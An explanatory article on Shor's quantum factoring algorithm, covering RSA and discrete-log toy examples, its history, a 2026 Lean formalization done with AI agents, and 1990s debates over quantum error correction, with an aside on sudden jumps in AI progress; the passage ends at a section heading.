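# Shor's Algorithm: A Breakthrough Waiting for Hardware, and What It Suggests About Sudden Jumps in AI

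## What did Shor's algorithm change in 1994, and what did it leave unchanged?

Shor's algorithm finds the prime factors of a large whole number on a quantum computer, a machine that computes with the quantum states of objects such as atoms or superconducting circuits. Peter Shor, a mathematician then at Bell Labs, discovered it in April 1994, shortly after finding a related algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem. Most of the public-key cryptography used then and now is secure only while both problems stay hard. No quantum computer large enough to attack a real key existed in 1994, and none exists as of December 2026.

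### Factoring, discrete logarithms and keys

Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets over a public channel. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps private a second key, which is the only one that can decrypt those messages. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, builds both keys from two prime numbers.

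A toy key built from the primes 3 and 11 shows the mechanism. Their product, N = 33, is public, and so is an exponent, e = 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Since 4³ = 64, the remainder is 31. The owner decrypts with a secret exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. The exponent d = 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves remainder 4, the original message.

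An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31. To compute d she needs (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 20 here, and to get that she needs the primes p and q. Atkins, Graff and colleagues point out in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* that knowing (p − 1)(q − 1) is equivalent to knowing the primes. They also caution that nobody has shown that an attacker must factor N to read an RSA message, although no faster general method has been published. This caution still applies. Factoring 33 takes a moment, but RSA-2048 uses a 2,048-bit N, which has about 617 decimal digits. Conventional computers have no practical way to factor a properly made N of that size, as Business Standard's *Explained* notes. Websites and software publishers use RSA mainly to prove identity and sign updates, while faster ciphers with a single shared key encrypt most of the data.

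Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on such a shared key in public, relies on the discrete logarithm instead. Suppose they publicly agree on the prime 11 and the base 2. One picks the secret exponent 9 and sends the remainder when 2⁹ = 512 is divided by 11, which is 6. The other picks 8 and sends the remainder for 2⁸ = 256, which is 3. Each then raises the number received to their own secret exponent and divides by 11 again. Both get the remainder 4, from 3⁹ and 6⁸, and this is their shared key. An eavesdropper who knows 11, 2, 6 and 3 has to find the exponent of 2 that leaves 6, which is called the discrete logarithm. With a prime of several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way to find it on an ordinary computer.

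Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the same idea but replaces powers of a number with points on a curve and a rule for adding them. The public key is a fixed point added to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker has to recover that number. The best shortcuts for ordinary discrete logarithms fail on well-chosen curves, so a 256-bit curve gives roughly the protection of a 3,072-bit RSA key. Shor's method, however, also works on elliptic curves.

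### How cost grows with the length of a key

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the input gets longer. If the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of bits, such as the square or the cube, the method runs in polynomial time, and they call it efficient. A method takes exponential time if the work doubles with every extra bit, or every few extra bits. Trial division, which tries one possible divisor after another, takes exponential time. For a 2,048-bit number, it may have to try divisors up to 2¹⁰²⁴.

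Sub-exponential cost lies in between, and the best classical factoring method belongs there. This is the number field sieve, whose running time on a number N grows roughly as

exp( c · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

where ln is the natural logarithm and c is about 1.92 for numbers without special structure. The exponent contains only the cube root of the number's length, with a slowly growing correction, so the sieve easily beats trial division. It is still far from polynomial. Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, leaves c unspecified and calls the sieve an exponential-time algorithm; present usage says sub-exponential.

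With ordinary long multiplication, the number of quantum logic operations, or gates, in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits in the number being factored. Almost all of these gates are used to raise a number to a large power and take the remainder. Faster multiplication brings the growth close to the square of the number of bits, but is only worthwhile for very long numbers.

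The table compares the three kinds of growth. The figures for the best classical attack are the usual working estimates, from Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The other two columns are simple arithmetic that leaves out constant factors.

| Length of N in bits | Cube of the length | Best classical attack | Trial division |
|---|---|---|---|
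| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁵¹² |
| 2,048 | 2³³ | 2¹¹² | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 3,072 | about 2³⁵ | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁵³⁶ |

Doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the classical work by 2³², about four billion, and the cubic count of quantum gates by eight. At a billion billion operations a second, a classical machine would need about 165 million years to perform the 2¹¹² operations for the longer key. A quantum gate may take far longer than a classical operation, so the columns are not directly comparable, but no plausible difference in speed would close a gap this large.

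The classical column lists the best published method, but a better one could exist, and in late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had found one. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), a news-site item of 30 November, reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing the matter and that no laboratory had publicly claimed the result. The rumour is unverified, and even if true, it might change little in practice. unwire.hk's *OpenAI、Anthropic 傳突破 RSA 加密技術* (2026), relaying a report in *Nature*, noted that a polynomial-time method can still require too much computation to run.

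### The record in April 1994

In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public with a $100 prize for decrypting a message encrypted under a 129-digit number, later known as RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years on a hypothetical machine that did one modular multiplication every nanosecond.

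The RSA-129 challenge number was factored less than 17 years after it was published. Atkins, Graff and colleagues (1994) announced the two primes in *RSA-129*, after about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries had spent eight months on the computation. They put the work at roughly 5,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is a year of computing at a million instructions per second. The volunteers used more than 1,600 machines, mostly overnight and at weekends, and one company got the program working on two fax machines.

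The team used the quadratic sieve, an older relative of the number field sieve. It looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder on division by N. For the toy key, 7² = 49 and 4² = 16 both leave 16 on division by 33, and the difference 7 − 4 = 3 shares the factor 3 with 33. Each such pair has an even chance of giving a useful factor. The volunteers' machines collected more than eight million partial results, which a parallel computer combined in 45 hours. The first three pairs gave no useful factor. The fourth factored the number on 2 April 1994 and revealed the message: "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage."

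Rivest's estimate failed mostly because factoring methods improved. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he also miscounted a zero, and that the right figure for the methods of 1977 was 4 quadrillion years. They calculate that the same imaginary machine, using the elliptic curve method of factoring, would have had a fair chance of finishing in two months. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than his figure, without any change in hardware. They concluded that an organisation with a few million dollars and a few months could break the 512-bit RSA keys then in common use. Longer keys were well out of reach, and classical records have since risen only to 896 bits.

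### Qubits, superposition and measurement

Shor found his factoring method in the same month. It needs a quantum computer, whose unit of information is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit has a number, called an amplitude, for each of those values. Amplitudes are complex numbers and can be negative. A state with more than one nonzero amplitude is called a superposition. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits.

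Nobody can read these amplitudes directly. Measurement yields a single string at random, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. It also leaves the register in the observed state, so the rest of the superposition is lost.

A quantum computer can put every candidate factor into an equal superposition, but measuring it then gives one candidate at random, which is no better than guessing. The common account of quantum computers, that they try all answers at once and report the right one, is therefore wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this idea the fundamental misstep of popular writing on the subject in his 2021 Quanta Magazine column, *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*

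The advantage comes from interference. Contributions to an amplitude can cancel, while probabilities can only add. Shor gives an example with one qubit, whose two basic states are written |0⟩ and |1⟩. A certain gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so measuring either output gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the gate's input is instead the superposition (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, the two contributions to |0⟩ cancel and the measurement always gives 1. If the input is (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it always gives 0, although measuring the two inputs directly could not have told them apart.

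A quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers mostly cancel out and useful ones reinforce one another, without knowing the answer beforehand. This is possible only for problems with a suitable structure. In factoring, the remainders of successive powers repeat in a hidden pattern, which Shor's algorithm brings out. Aaronson writes that for many other hard problems, most experts expect a modest gain or none. He also warns against asking how many times faster a quantum computer is, because the advantage is that the number of steps grows more slowly as inputs get larger. For small inputs, he adds, the quantum computer will be slower and more expensive than a laptop.

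### A lower cost class and the same keys

Before 1994, most computer scientists believed that an ordinary computer, idealised as a Turing machine, could imitate any physical computing device with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. This belief is called the quantitative Church's thesis. If it is true, a problem that is hard for one kind of machine is hard for all of them.

Shor's result challenged that belief. At least one of three things must now be true: the thesis fails, ordinary computers can factor efficiently by some unpublished method, or a large quantum computer is physically impossible. Samuel Lomonaco writes in his lecture *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm* that Shor "suddenly changed the rules of the game". That is fair in the theory of computation, where factoring went within a week from having no known polynomial-time method on any machine that physics seemed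 to allow to having one.

In practice, no key became less safe that day. Breaking an RSA key in May 1994 took the same sieve algorithms and as much computing as it had in March. Shor wrote in his paper, "Currently, nobody knows how to build a quantum computer", and he thought it possible that small machines would work while larger ones met fundamental difficulties. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls the main objection of the time, which the physicist Rolf Landauer raised that May. Without error correction, a computation of a billion steps needs each step to be accurate to one part in a billion. A serious factoring job takes about a billion steps, and experimental physicists regarded that accuracy as absolutely impossible.

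In April 1994, volunteers using an old sieve method undermined the security of 512-bit keys, but theorists learned little they had not expected. Shor's result the same month overturned a belief about computation. It weakened no encryption then in use, except perhaps for secrets that had to last for decades, since an enemy could store the encrypted text and wait for a quantum computer.

### Discontinuity and overhang

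A discontinuity is progress far ahead of the past trend, measured by how many years early it came. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of sudden jumps in the history of technology, gives the example of a measure that stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

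By this definition, the answer for Shor's algorithm depends on what one measures. The number of steps needed by the best known factoring method fell sharply in 1994, if one counts methods for any machine that can be described. The largest RSA challenge number that anyone had factored had 129 digits both before and after Shor's discovery.

A hardware overhang occurs when there is more than enough hardware for a task, but it goes unused for that task because nobody knows the right algorithm. An algorithm waiting for hardware is the reverse: people know the algorithm but have no machine that can run it at a useful size.

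People who forecast AI care about both because they disagree over whether AI will improve steadily or in a leap. If chips are plentiful and only an idea is missing, the idea might take effect across all of them at once. If ideas usually wait for machines, their effects might arrive more gradually and be easier to foresee. AI Impacts collected its cases to find out how common large jumps have been elsewhere, as a baseline for AI. In a separate essay, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group says it has seen no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where the rate is very low, and it considers the question open. Shor's algorithm is useful evidence because the idea has an exact date, engineers can calculate what machine it needs, and the wait has lasted 32 years.

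## How does the algorithm work, and where did the idea come from?

Shor's algorithm uses an ordinary computer and a quantum computer. The ordinary computer turns the factoring problem into one of finding how often a sequence repeats. The quantum computer finds the answer, and the ordinary computer uses it to work out the factors. Factoring 21 is a small enough example to follow through every step.

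### From factors to a period

Let N = 21, and pick a smaller number at random as the base, here a = 2. If the base happened to share a factor with N, the job would already be over, because Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers quickly even when they have hundreds of digits. The numbers 2 and 21 share no factor, so the next step is to look at the powers of 2. On division by 21 they leave the remainders

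1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The sixth power leaves a remainder of 1, and the remainders repeat from there. The smallest positive exponent that gives a remainder of 1 is called the period, or order, and is written r, so here r = 6.

The period leads to the factors through the identity x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). Dividing 2⁶ by 21 leaves remainder 1, so 21 divides 2⁶ − 1 = 63, which splits into (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1) = 7 × 9. It divides this product but neither 7 nor 9 alone. *Shor's Algorithm for Factoring Large Integers* (Lavor, Manssur and Portugal, 2008) explains that this can happen only if both numbers share a factor with N, which here is 21. The greatest common divisor of 7 and 21 is 7, and that of 9 and 21 is 3.

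The squares of 8 and 1 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 21. The quadratic sieve that the RSA-129 volunteers used looks for pairs like this, but it has to assemble one from millions of partial results, while the period gives one directly.

Some bases fail. The base 4 has period 3, which is odd, so there is no half-period to use. The base 5 has period 6, but 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 21, so 5³ + 1 is a multiple of 21 and the greatest common divisors are only 21 and 1. Shor shows that at least half of the possible bases work when N is the product of two different odd primes. For 21, exactly six of the twelve possible bases work.

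Shor credits this reduction to work that Gary Miller published in 1976. It was of little use for factoring at the time because nobody knew a fast way to find the period. For RSA-2048, the period can be hundreds of digits long, so no computer could list the remainders until they repeat.

### Finding the period by interference

The quantum computer uses two registers, one for an exponent x and one for the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 21. Shor gives the first register Q possible values, where Q is the power of 2 between N² and 2N². For N = 21, N² is 441, so Q is 512 and the register has nine qubits. The second register needs five qubits, enough to write any remainder below 21.

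The run begins by putting each of the nine qubits into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, so that all 512 exponents have the same amplitude. Next comes modular exponentiation, which raises the base to the power x and writes the remainder into the second register. It acts on the whole superposition and produces the state

(|0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|2⟩ + |2⟩|4⟩ + |3⟩|8⟩ + … + |511⟩|2⟩) / √512

in which every exponent stands beside its own remainder. The two registers are now entangled, meaning that neither has a definite state of its own.

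The state now covers all 512 powers, but measuring it would return only one random exponent and its remainder, such as 208 and 16, which a pocket calculator could have computed. The exponents that leave 16 are 4, 10, 16 and so on up to 508, always 6 apart. One reading gives only one of these exponents, which isn't enough to find the spacing. A second run would probably return a different remainder, whose exponents start from another point.

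The quantum Fourier transform makes the spacing visible. It turns each exponent x into a superposition of all 512 possible outputs y, with the amplitude

exp(2πi · xy / 512) / √512

One can picture this complex number as a short arrow rotated through xy/512 full turns. The amplitude for an output y is the sum of the arrows from all exponents that share a remainder.

The remainder 16 has 85 such exponents, spaced 6 apart, so each arrow points 6y/512 of a turn further round than the one before. If y = 85, the step is 510/512 of a turn, less than 1.5 degrees short of a full circle. The 85 arrows point in roughly the same direction, and their sum is about 70 arrows long. If y = 40, the step is 240/512, almost half a turn, so neighbouring arrows nearly cancel and their sum is less than half an arrow long. Across all remainders, a measurement gives 85 in about 11 per cent of runs and 40 in about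 one in 100,000.

Changing the starting point of the exponents, say from 4 to 5, turns every arrow in the sum by the same angle, which leaves the sum's length unchanged. The transform therefore removes the random offset that made the earlier measurement useless, but keeps the spacing.

The likely outputs are 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427, the whole numbers nearest the multiples of 512/6 (about 85.3). Lomonaco and Kauffman (2006) work through the same case in *Quantum Hidden Subgroup Algorithms* and put the chance of reading one of these six numbers at just over 0.78.

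The quantum computer detects the period of the whole sequence of remainders without ever testing a candidate divisor. Because the remainders repeat at a regular interval, the arrows line up at a few outputs, creating peaks, and cancel at most others. If the remainders followed no pattern, these peaks would not appear.

### From a reading to the factors

Suppose the measurement gives 85. The ordinary computer now knows that 85/512 is close to a fraction d/r, where r is the period and d is some unknown whole number. It finds the fraction by writing 85/512 as a continued fraction:

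85/512 = 1 / (6 + 2/85) = 1 / (6 + 1/(42 + 1/2))

Cutting this off at successive points gives closer and closer approximations, first 1/6 and then 42/253. The period must be smaller than 21, which rules out 253 and leaves 6 as the candidate. 2⁶ does leave remainder 1 when divided by 21, and the greatest common divisors of 21 with 2³ − 1 and 2³ + 1 are the factors 7 and 3.

The large first register makes this rounding safe. Two different fractions with denominators below N are more than 1/N² apart, and Q is at least N², so at most one of them can lie within 1/(2Q) of the reading. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), a study of one possible hardware design, shows the effect of register size for a period of 6. A register with between r and r² values separates the peaks, but is too coarse for continued fractions to identify the period. Going beyond r² adds computation without any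 benefit. The designer does not know r beforehand, so uses N², which is always enough.

A reading of 171 is less helpful because it is close to 2/6 of 512, and the continued fraction gives that fraction in its lowest terms, 1/3. The denominator, 3, fails the check because 2³ leaves a remainder of 8. The table lists all six peaks, with their chances calculated from the formula above.

| Reading | Near | Lowest terms | Candidate period | Chance |
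|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/6 | 0 | none | 16.7% |
| 85 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 6, correct | 11.4% |
| 171 | 2/6 | 1/3 | 3, fails | 11.4% |
| 256 | 3/6 | 1/2 | 2, fails | 16.7% |
| 341 | 4/6 | 2/3 | 3, fails | 11.4% |
| 427 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6, correct | 11.4% |

Only 85 and 427 give the period directly, with a combined chance of about 0.23, or slightly more if we count neighbouring readings such as 84 and 86, which also round to 1/6. If a reading fails, we can run the quantum computer again, but Shor recommends doing more ordinary computing on each reading first, because he assumes quantum computing will cost more. If the candidate 3 fails, for example, the ordinary computer can try its small multiples, and the first one, 6, succeeds. It can also combine two failed candidates by taking their least common multiple, which for 2 and 3 is 6.

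For large numbers, the number of runs the basic method needs grows very slowly, like the logarithm of the logarithm of the period r. Trying enough multiples of each candidate period reduces the expected number of runs to a constant. An unlucky reading only adds time, because the ordinary computer can check any proposed period, and anyone can check the final factors by multiplying them.

Shor's own example factors N = 33, which is also the toy key from the previous section. With base 5 the period is 10, so the half-period power is 5⁵, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 33. Subtracting and adding 1 gives 22 and 24, whose greatest common divisors with 33 are the secret primes, 11 and 3.

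### Which step costs most

Modular exponentiation takes most of the time and space. To avoid multiplying 2 by itself x times, an ordinary computer first uses repeated squaring to find the remainders of 2¹, 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on when divided by N, and the designer builds these constants into the circuit. For N = 21 they are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, … The circuit then goes through the bits of x and multiplies by the matching constant wherever the bit is 1. For example, 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, so for x = 13 the product is 4 × 16 × 2 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 21.

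For RSA-2048 in this textbook form, the exponent has about 4,096 bits, and each bit controls a multiplication of 2,048-bit numbers. Each multiplication consists of about 2,048 additions, and each addition needs a number of gates proportional to the length of the numbers. Multiplying these three factors together gives the cubic growth.

Every operation in a quantum circuit except measurement must be reversible, meaning that the output determines the input. Ordinary circuits can use irreversible gates such as AND, which gives 0 for three different inputs. A Toffoli gate avoids this ambiguity by keeping its first two bits and flipping a third only if both are 1. Toffoli gates can carry out any ordinary computation reversibly, and engineers usually measure how much computation a factoring circuit does by counting them.

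Reversible arithmetic leaves intermediate results in scratch qubits, and these would ruin the interference. If the scratch qubits held different values for the exponents 4 and 10, the two arrows would belong to different final states and could not add or cancel. Shor therefore uses a method Charles Bennett published in 1973. The circuit computes the result, copies it to a clean register and then runs the computation backwards to reset the scratch qubits.

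The Fourier transform needs far fewer gates than the arithmetic. On nine qubits it takes nine one-qubit gates and 36 two-qubit gates. On 4,096 qubits, the number used to factor a 2,048-bit number, it takes about 8.4 million two-qubit gates, most of which make such small adjustments that the designer can leave them out. The gate count for the arithmetic grows roughly as the cube of the number's length in bits, which for 2,048 bits is more than eight billion, before any constant factors. Later improvements to the circuits have therefore concentrated on the arithmetic.

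### The same method for discrete logarithms

In the earlier Diffie-Hellman example, with the prime 11 and the base 2, one person chose the secret exponent 8 and sent 3. An eavesdropper wants to recover the 8. Shor's method uses two exponents, a and b, and computes the remainder of

2ᵃ × 3⁻ᵇ

on division by 11, where 3⁻¹ means 4, because 3 × 4 leaves 1. Since 3 is itself the remainder of 2⁸, the expression equals 2 raised to the power a − 8b. Its value stays the same whenever a goes up by 8 and b by 1. The secret exponent has become the direction of a repeating pattern in two dimensions.

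The quantum computer puts a and b into superposition in two registers, computes the expression in a third, and applies a Fourier transform to each of the first two. In an idealised version where a and b each take exactly ten values, interference leaves only pairs of readings (c, d) for which 8c + d is a multiple of 10, such as (3, 6). The eavesdropper does not know the 8, so she writes r in its place and looks for a value that makes 3r + 6 a multiple of 10. Only r = 8 does. A reading with c = 5 would leave several possibilities, and she would have to run the computation again.

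The number of values a real register can hold is a power of two, so the readings need rounding here too, and the analysis is harder than for factoring. Shor proves only that each run has at least a 1 in 480 chance of giving what he calls a good reading. That is enough for the algorithm to run in polynomial time, and he expected a practical program to do much better.

The argument depends little on ordinary multiplication. It requires a group whose size is known and whose elements can be combined and inverted efficiently, and elliptic curves provide such groups. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* treats factoring and discrete logarithms as the same task, finding a hidden subgroup. In this task, a function's value stays the same when its input shifts by certain amounts, and the algorithm has to find those amounts. For the powers of 2 modulo 21, they are the multiples of 6.

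### From Deutsch to Shor

According to Shor, the physicist Richard Feynman was apparently the first to suggest, in 1982, that quantum mechanics might be computationally more powerful than a Turing machine. In 1985 another physicist, David Deutsch, asked the question explicitly and defined a quantum version of the Turing machine. For several years the known advantages were small. In 1992 Deutsch and Richard Jozsa found a problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly and with certainty, but an ordinary computer can also solve it quickly if it makes random choices and is allowed occasional errors.

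Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani went further in 1993. They used a black-box problem, in which the computer can request a function's values without seeing how the function works. Shor credits their paper with a problem that takes polynomial time on a quantum computer but more than polynomial time on any ordinary computer, even one that makes random choices. The simpler problem now named after them has only a polynomial advantage, according to Ronald de Wolf's lecture notes, *Quantum Computing* (2019).

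Daniel Simon then found a cleaner and larger gap. In his problem, a black-box function takes a string of n bits, and the task is to find a hidden string s. Flipping the input bits wherever s has a 1 leaves the output unchanged. *Quantum Algorithms* (2008) gives the number of queries needed as about n on a quantum computer and on the order of 2^(n/2) on an ordinary one. For 100 bits, that is roughly a hundred queries against a million billion. The hidden string is a kind of period, and Simon found it with a Fourier transform suited to strings of bits.

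Shor recalls hearing Vazirani speak at Bell Labs in 1992. The talk intrigued him, but the problem in it seemed contrived, and he began to look for a real one. Shor writes that he got nowhere until he read Simon's paper, which he saw because he was on the committee that chose papers for the 1994 STOC, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. The committee rejected the paper although he argued for it. Shor has also heard that Simon had set out to prove the opposite of his result, that quantum computers are no more powerful than digital ones.

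Shor knew that Fourier transforms find periods and that discrete logarithms involve periodicity. He told nobody what he was trying because he thought it so unlikely to work. He first solved a special case that ordinary computers could already solve in polynomial time, but his method was completely different, which encouraged him to continue. The general case had seemed to need a Fourier transform modulo P − 1, where P is the prime modulus, but he then realised that he could use a somewhat larger number in place of P − 1.

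Shor had the discrete logarithm algorithm in April 1994. His colleague Jeff Lagarias checked it and found one small, easily fixed error. Shor presented it at a Tuesday seminar at Bell Labs and solved factoring later the same week. That weekend Vazirani telephoned, having heard that Shor could factor on a quantum computer. This was a garbled account of the talk, which had been about discrete logarithms, but it happened to be true by the time he called.

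Shor credits Deutsch and Don Coppersmith with independently finding a simple construction of the Fourier transform for registers whose size is a power of 2. Coppersmith also showed that one can leave out the transform's smallest adjustments, which would have been very hard to make accurately. His work made the algorithm simpler and more practical, but Shor's first published version did not depend on it and used a different construction, for sizes with only small prime factors.

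### How large was the last step?

Much of the algorithm already existed when Shor began. Miller's reduction was 18 years old, continued fractions were far older, Bennett had shown how to make arithmetic reversible, and Simon had shown that a quantum computer could find a hidden period exponentially faster than any ordinary computer. Shor says that factoring was fairly easy once he had an algorithm for discrete logarithms. The goal was already conceivable, too. *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), a collection of a physicist's letters, contains a second-hand story that Gilles Brassard, a founder of quantum cryptography, joked at a party about factoring numbers with quantum computers about a year before anyone knew how to do it.

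Even so, Shor says it "wasn't at all obvious" how to get from Simon's problem to his own. Simon's period lies on a hypercube, where each coordinate is 0 or 1. The period for discrete logarithms lies on a torus, a large two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join, and finding it requires a different Fourier transform. The committee's decision is some evidence that others did not see where Simon's paper would lead. In his factoring paper, Shor wrote that Simon's problem looked quite natural, but in his later survey *Introduction to Quantum Algorithms* he called it contrived, since it did not seem to have come up anywhere else.

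The technical step was therefore moderate, taking one well-placed person months rather than years, but its consequences were much larger. The theoretical advantage of quantum computers had grown in stages from 1992 to 1994, but they had no advantage on problems that anyone outside the field cared about. Shor's result suddenly gave them one. *Quantum Algorithms* describes the result as the move from black boxes to a problem of broad practical importance, and stresses that the earlier black-box work was fundamental to it.

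### A proof without a machine

Shor proved that his algorithm would work on an ideal quantum computer before anyone had a machine to run it on. His proof includes the number of gates required, a lower bound on the chance of success and an upper bound on the number of repetitions. Laboratories first ran a small version in 2001, but the proof did not depend on those demonstrations.

In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used AI agents to write parts of the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The agents searched the literature, broke claims into smaller ones, wrote the Lean code and repaired proofs that failed. The human authors chose the claims and decided whether each formal statement matched its source, which the kernel cannot check because it confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as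 written.

The two main theorems concern RSA-2048 and P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both theorems count logical qubits, which are reliable qubits encoded in many physical ones, and leave out noise, error correction and running time.

| | RSA-2048 | P-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | a prime factor | the private key |
| Stated chance of success | at least 2/3 | at least 2/3 |
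| Runs | 3 | 1 |
| Logical qubits | 6,190 | 2,330 |
| Toffoli gates in total | 8.1 billion | 126 billion |

These theorems are weaker than they appear because their inputs already contain the answers. The formal input for RSA-2048 includes the two prime factors, and the theorem is that the output is one of them. The input for P-256 includes the private key. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points and write that a complete execution starting only from public information "remains to be constructed".

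The gate and qubit counts come from earlier papers and are taken as given. The success figure for RSA-2048 assumes that three independent attempts each fail at most half the time, so all three fail at most one time in eight. That assumption is based on the textbook version of Shor's algorithm, but the gate counts are for a later variant by Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad, which finds the sum of the two primes as a short discrete logarithm. Zhang and colleagues say that a full analysis would have to establish the success rate and gate counts for the same circuit.

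The solid results are the lower-level ones. The kernel has checked that the circuits for modular addition, multiplication and exponentiation give the right answers and clear their scratch space. It has also checked that at least half of the possible bases lead to a factor, and that a measurement has a stated minimum chance of revealing the true period. For elliptic curves, it has checked the algebra that turns a good reading into the private key, but the arithmetic circuits still depend on components that the proof takes as given.

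An earlier formal proof by Peng, Hietala and colleagues (2023), written in the proof language Coq, covers more of the factoring algorithm in one piece than the Lean project does. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that it connects the arithmetic circuit, the measurement, the continued fractions, the recovery of the factors and the gate counts. The Lean project mainly adds the elliptic-curve case and a library of checked parts that others can reuse. Neither project changes the algorithm's standing among experts, who had accepted Shor's proof since the 1990s, or brings a working machine closer.

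## Why can no existing machine run it at a useful size?

The proofs of Shor's algorithm assume gates that never fail. On real machines, roughly one to a few in every thousand two-qubit gates fail, and the algorithm needs billions of gates. A machine can correct errors as they occur, but this takes hundreds of physical qubits for every logical qubit, and today's processors have a few hundred physical qubits in total.

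### Why small errors are fatal

If each gate fails with probability p, a computation of n gates runs without a fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, a circuit of 1,000 gates finishes without a fault 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 gates does so about once in 22,000 attempts. For a million gates the chance is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰, so repeating the run does not help. Landauer's 1994 objection rested on this arithmetic.

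Qubits also develop errors while they wait. If a stray photon or a neighbouring atom picks up a trace of whether a qubit is 0 or 1, it ruins the interference, just as an uncleared scratch qubit would. Physicists call this decoherence, and it happens even if nobody looks at the photon or atom.

### The case against, in 1996

Serge Haroche, a physicist in Paris who worked with single atoms and photons, told Physics Today in March 1996 that he considered a large-scale quantum computer "an impossibility". That August he and Jean-Michel Raimond set out their reasons in *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?*

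Without error correction, a quantum computation has a reasonable chance of success only if the time a qubit keeps its state, divided by the time one gate takes, is about the number of qubits times the number of gates. One estimate is that factoring even a four-bit number takes 20,000 gates on 20 qubits, which requires a ratio of about 400,000. The required ratio grows at least as the cube of the number's length, so a 400-bit number needs a ratio of at least 400 billion. The best ion gate at the time of that estimate took a tenth of a millisecond, so its qubits would have had to keep their state for a year to factor a number that long.

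Faster gates would not have solved the problem. A stronger laser makes the gate faster, but it also makes the ion more likely to jump to an unstable level and emit a photon, which ruins the state. Haroche and Raimond calculated that R for gates of this kind could not go much above three million at any laser power.

They knew of the first proposals for error correction but doubted them. The schemes required entangled states that nobody had yet made, and every imperfect step in detecting and repairing an error would introduce new errors. They wrote that correction would become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates.

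Christopher Monroe and David Wineland, whose group had built the ion gate, replied that November in Physics Today's *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*. Their gate had an R of only about 10, but they had built the apparatus with the least effort needed to show the effect, and they called the remaining pitfalls "technical, not fundamental". They also relayed word from Shor that error correction might work for computations of any length once R reached a threshold, perhaps between ten thousand and a hundred million. Haroche and Raimond answered that the probability of decoherence rises exponentially with the size of the system, and that the dispute would eventually be settled, perhaps in a decade. The question was still open in 2012, when Haroche and Wineland shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

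### Correcting a state that nobody can read

An ordinary computer protects data by copying it, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied, and measuring a qubit to check it destroys its superposition. In 1995 Shor found a way around both problems.

He started with a code that spreads one qubit over three, turning a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The three qubits are not independent copies, because measuring any one would settle the value of all three. Suppose the middle qubit flips, which leaves a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. The circuit compares the first qubit with the second, and the second with the third, using extra qubits that record only whether each pair agrees. This reveals nothing about a or b. Both pairs disagree in both parts of the superposition, so the middle qubit differs from the other two. Flipping it back restores the state.

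Qubits also suffer phase errors, which reverse the sign of b without changing the bit values and have no equivalent in ordinary bits. The three-qubit code makes these errors three times as likely. Shor realised that a simple one-qubit gate turns phase errors into bit errors and back. He therefore encoded the qubit in three qubits to guard against phase errors, then encoded each of those in three to guard against bit errors. The resulting nine-qubit code corrects any error on a single qubit.

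The code also deals with another of Landauer's objections, that a quantum computer is an analogue machine. In a digital circuit each voltage returns to 0 or 1, while amplitudes vary continuously and can drift slightly. A slightly rotated qubit is a superposition of the correct state and a small amount of the flipped one. When the circuit compares the pairs, the state becomes one or the other. Usually it becomes the correct state and the error vanishes. Occasionally it becomes the flipped state, which the code can repair.

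### The threshold theorem

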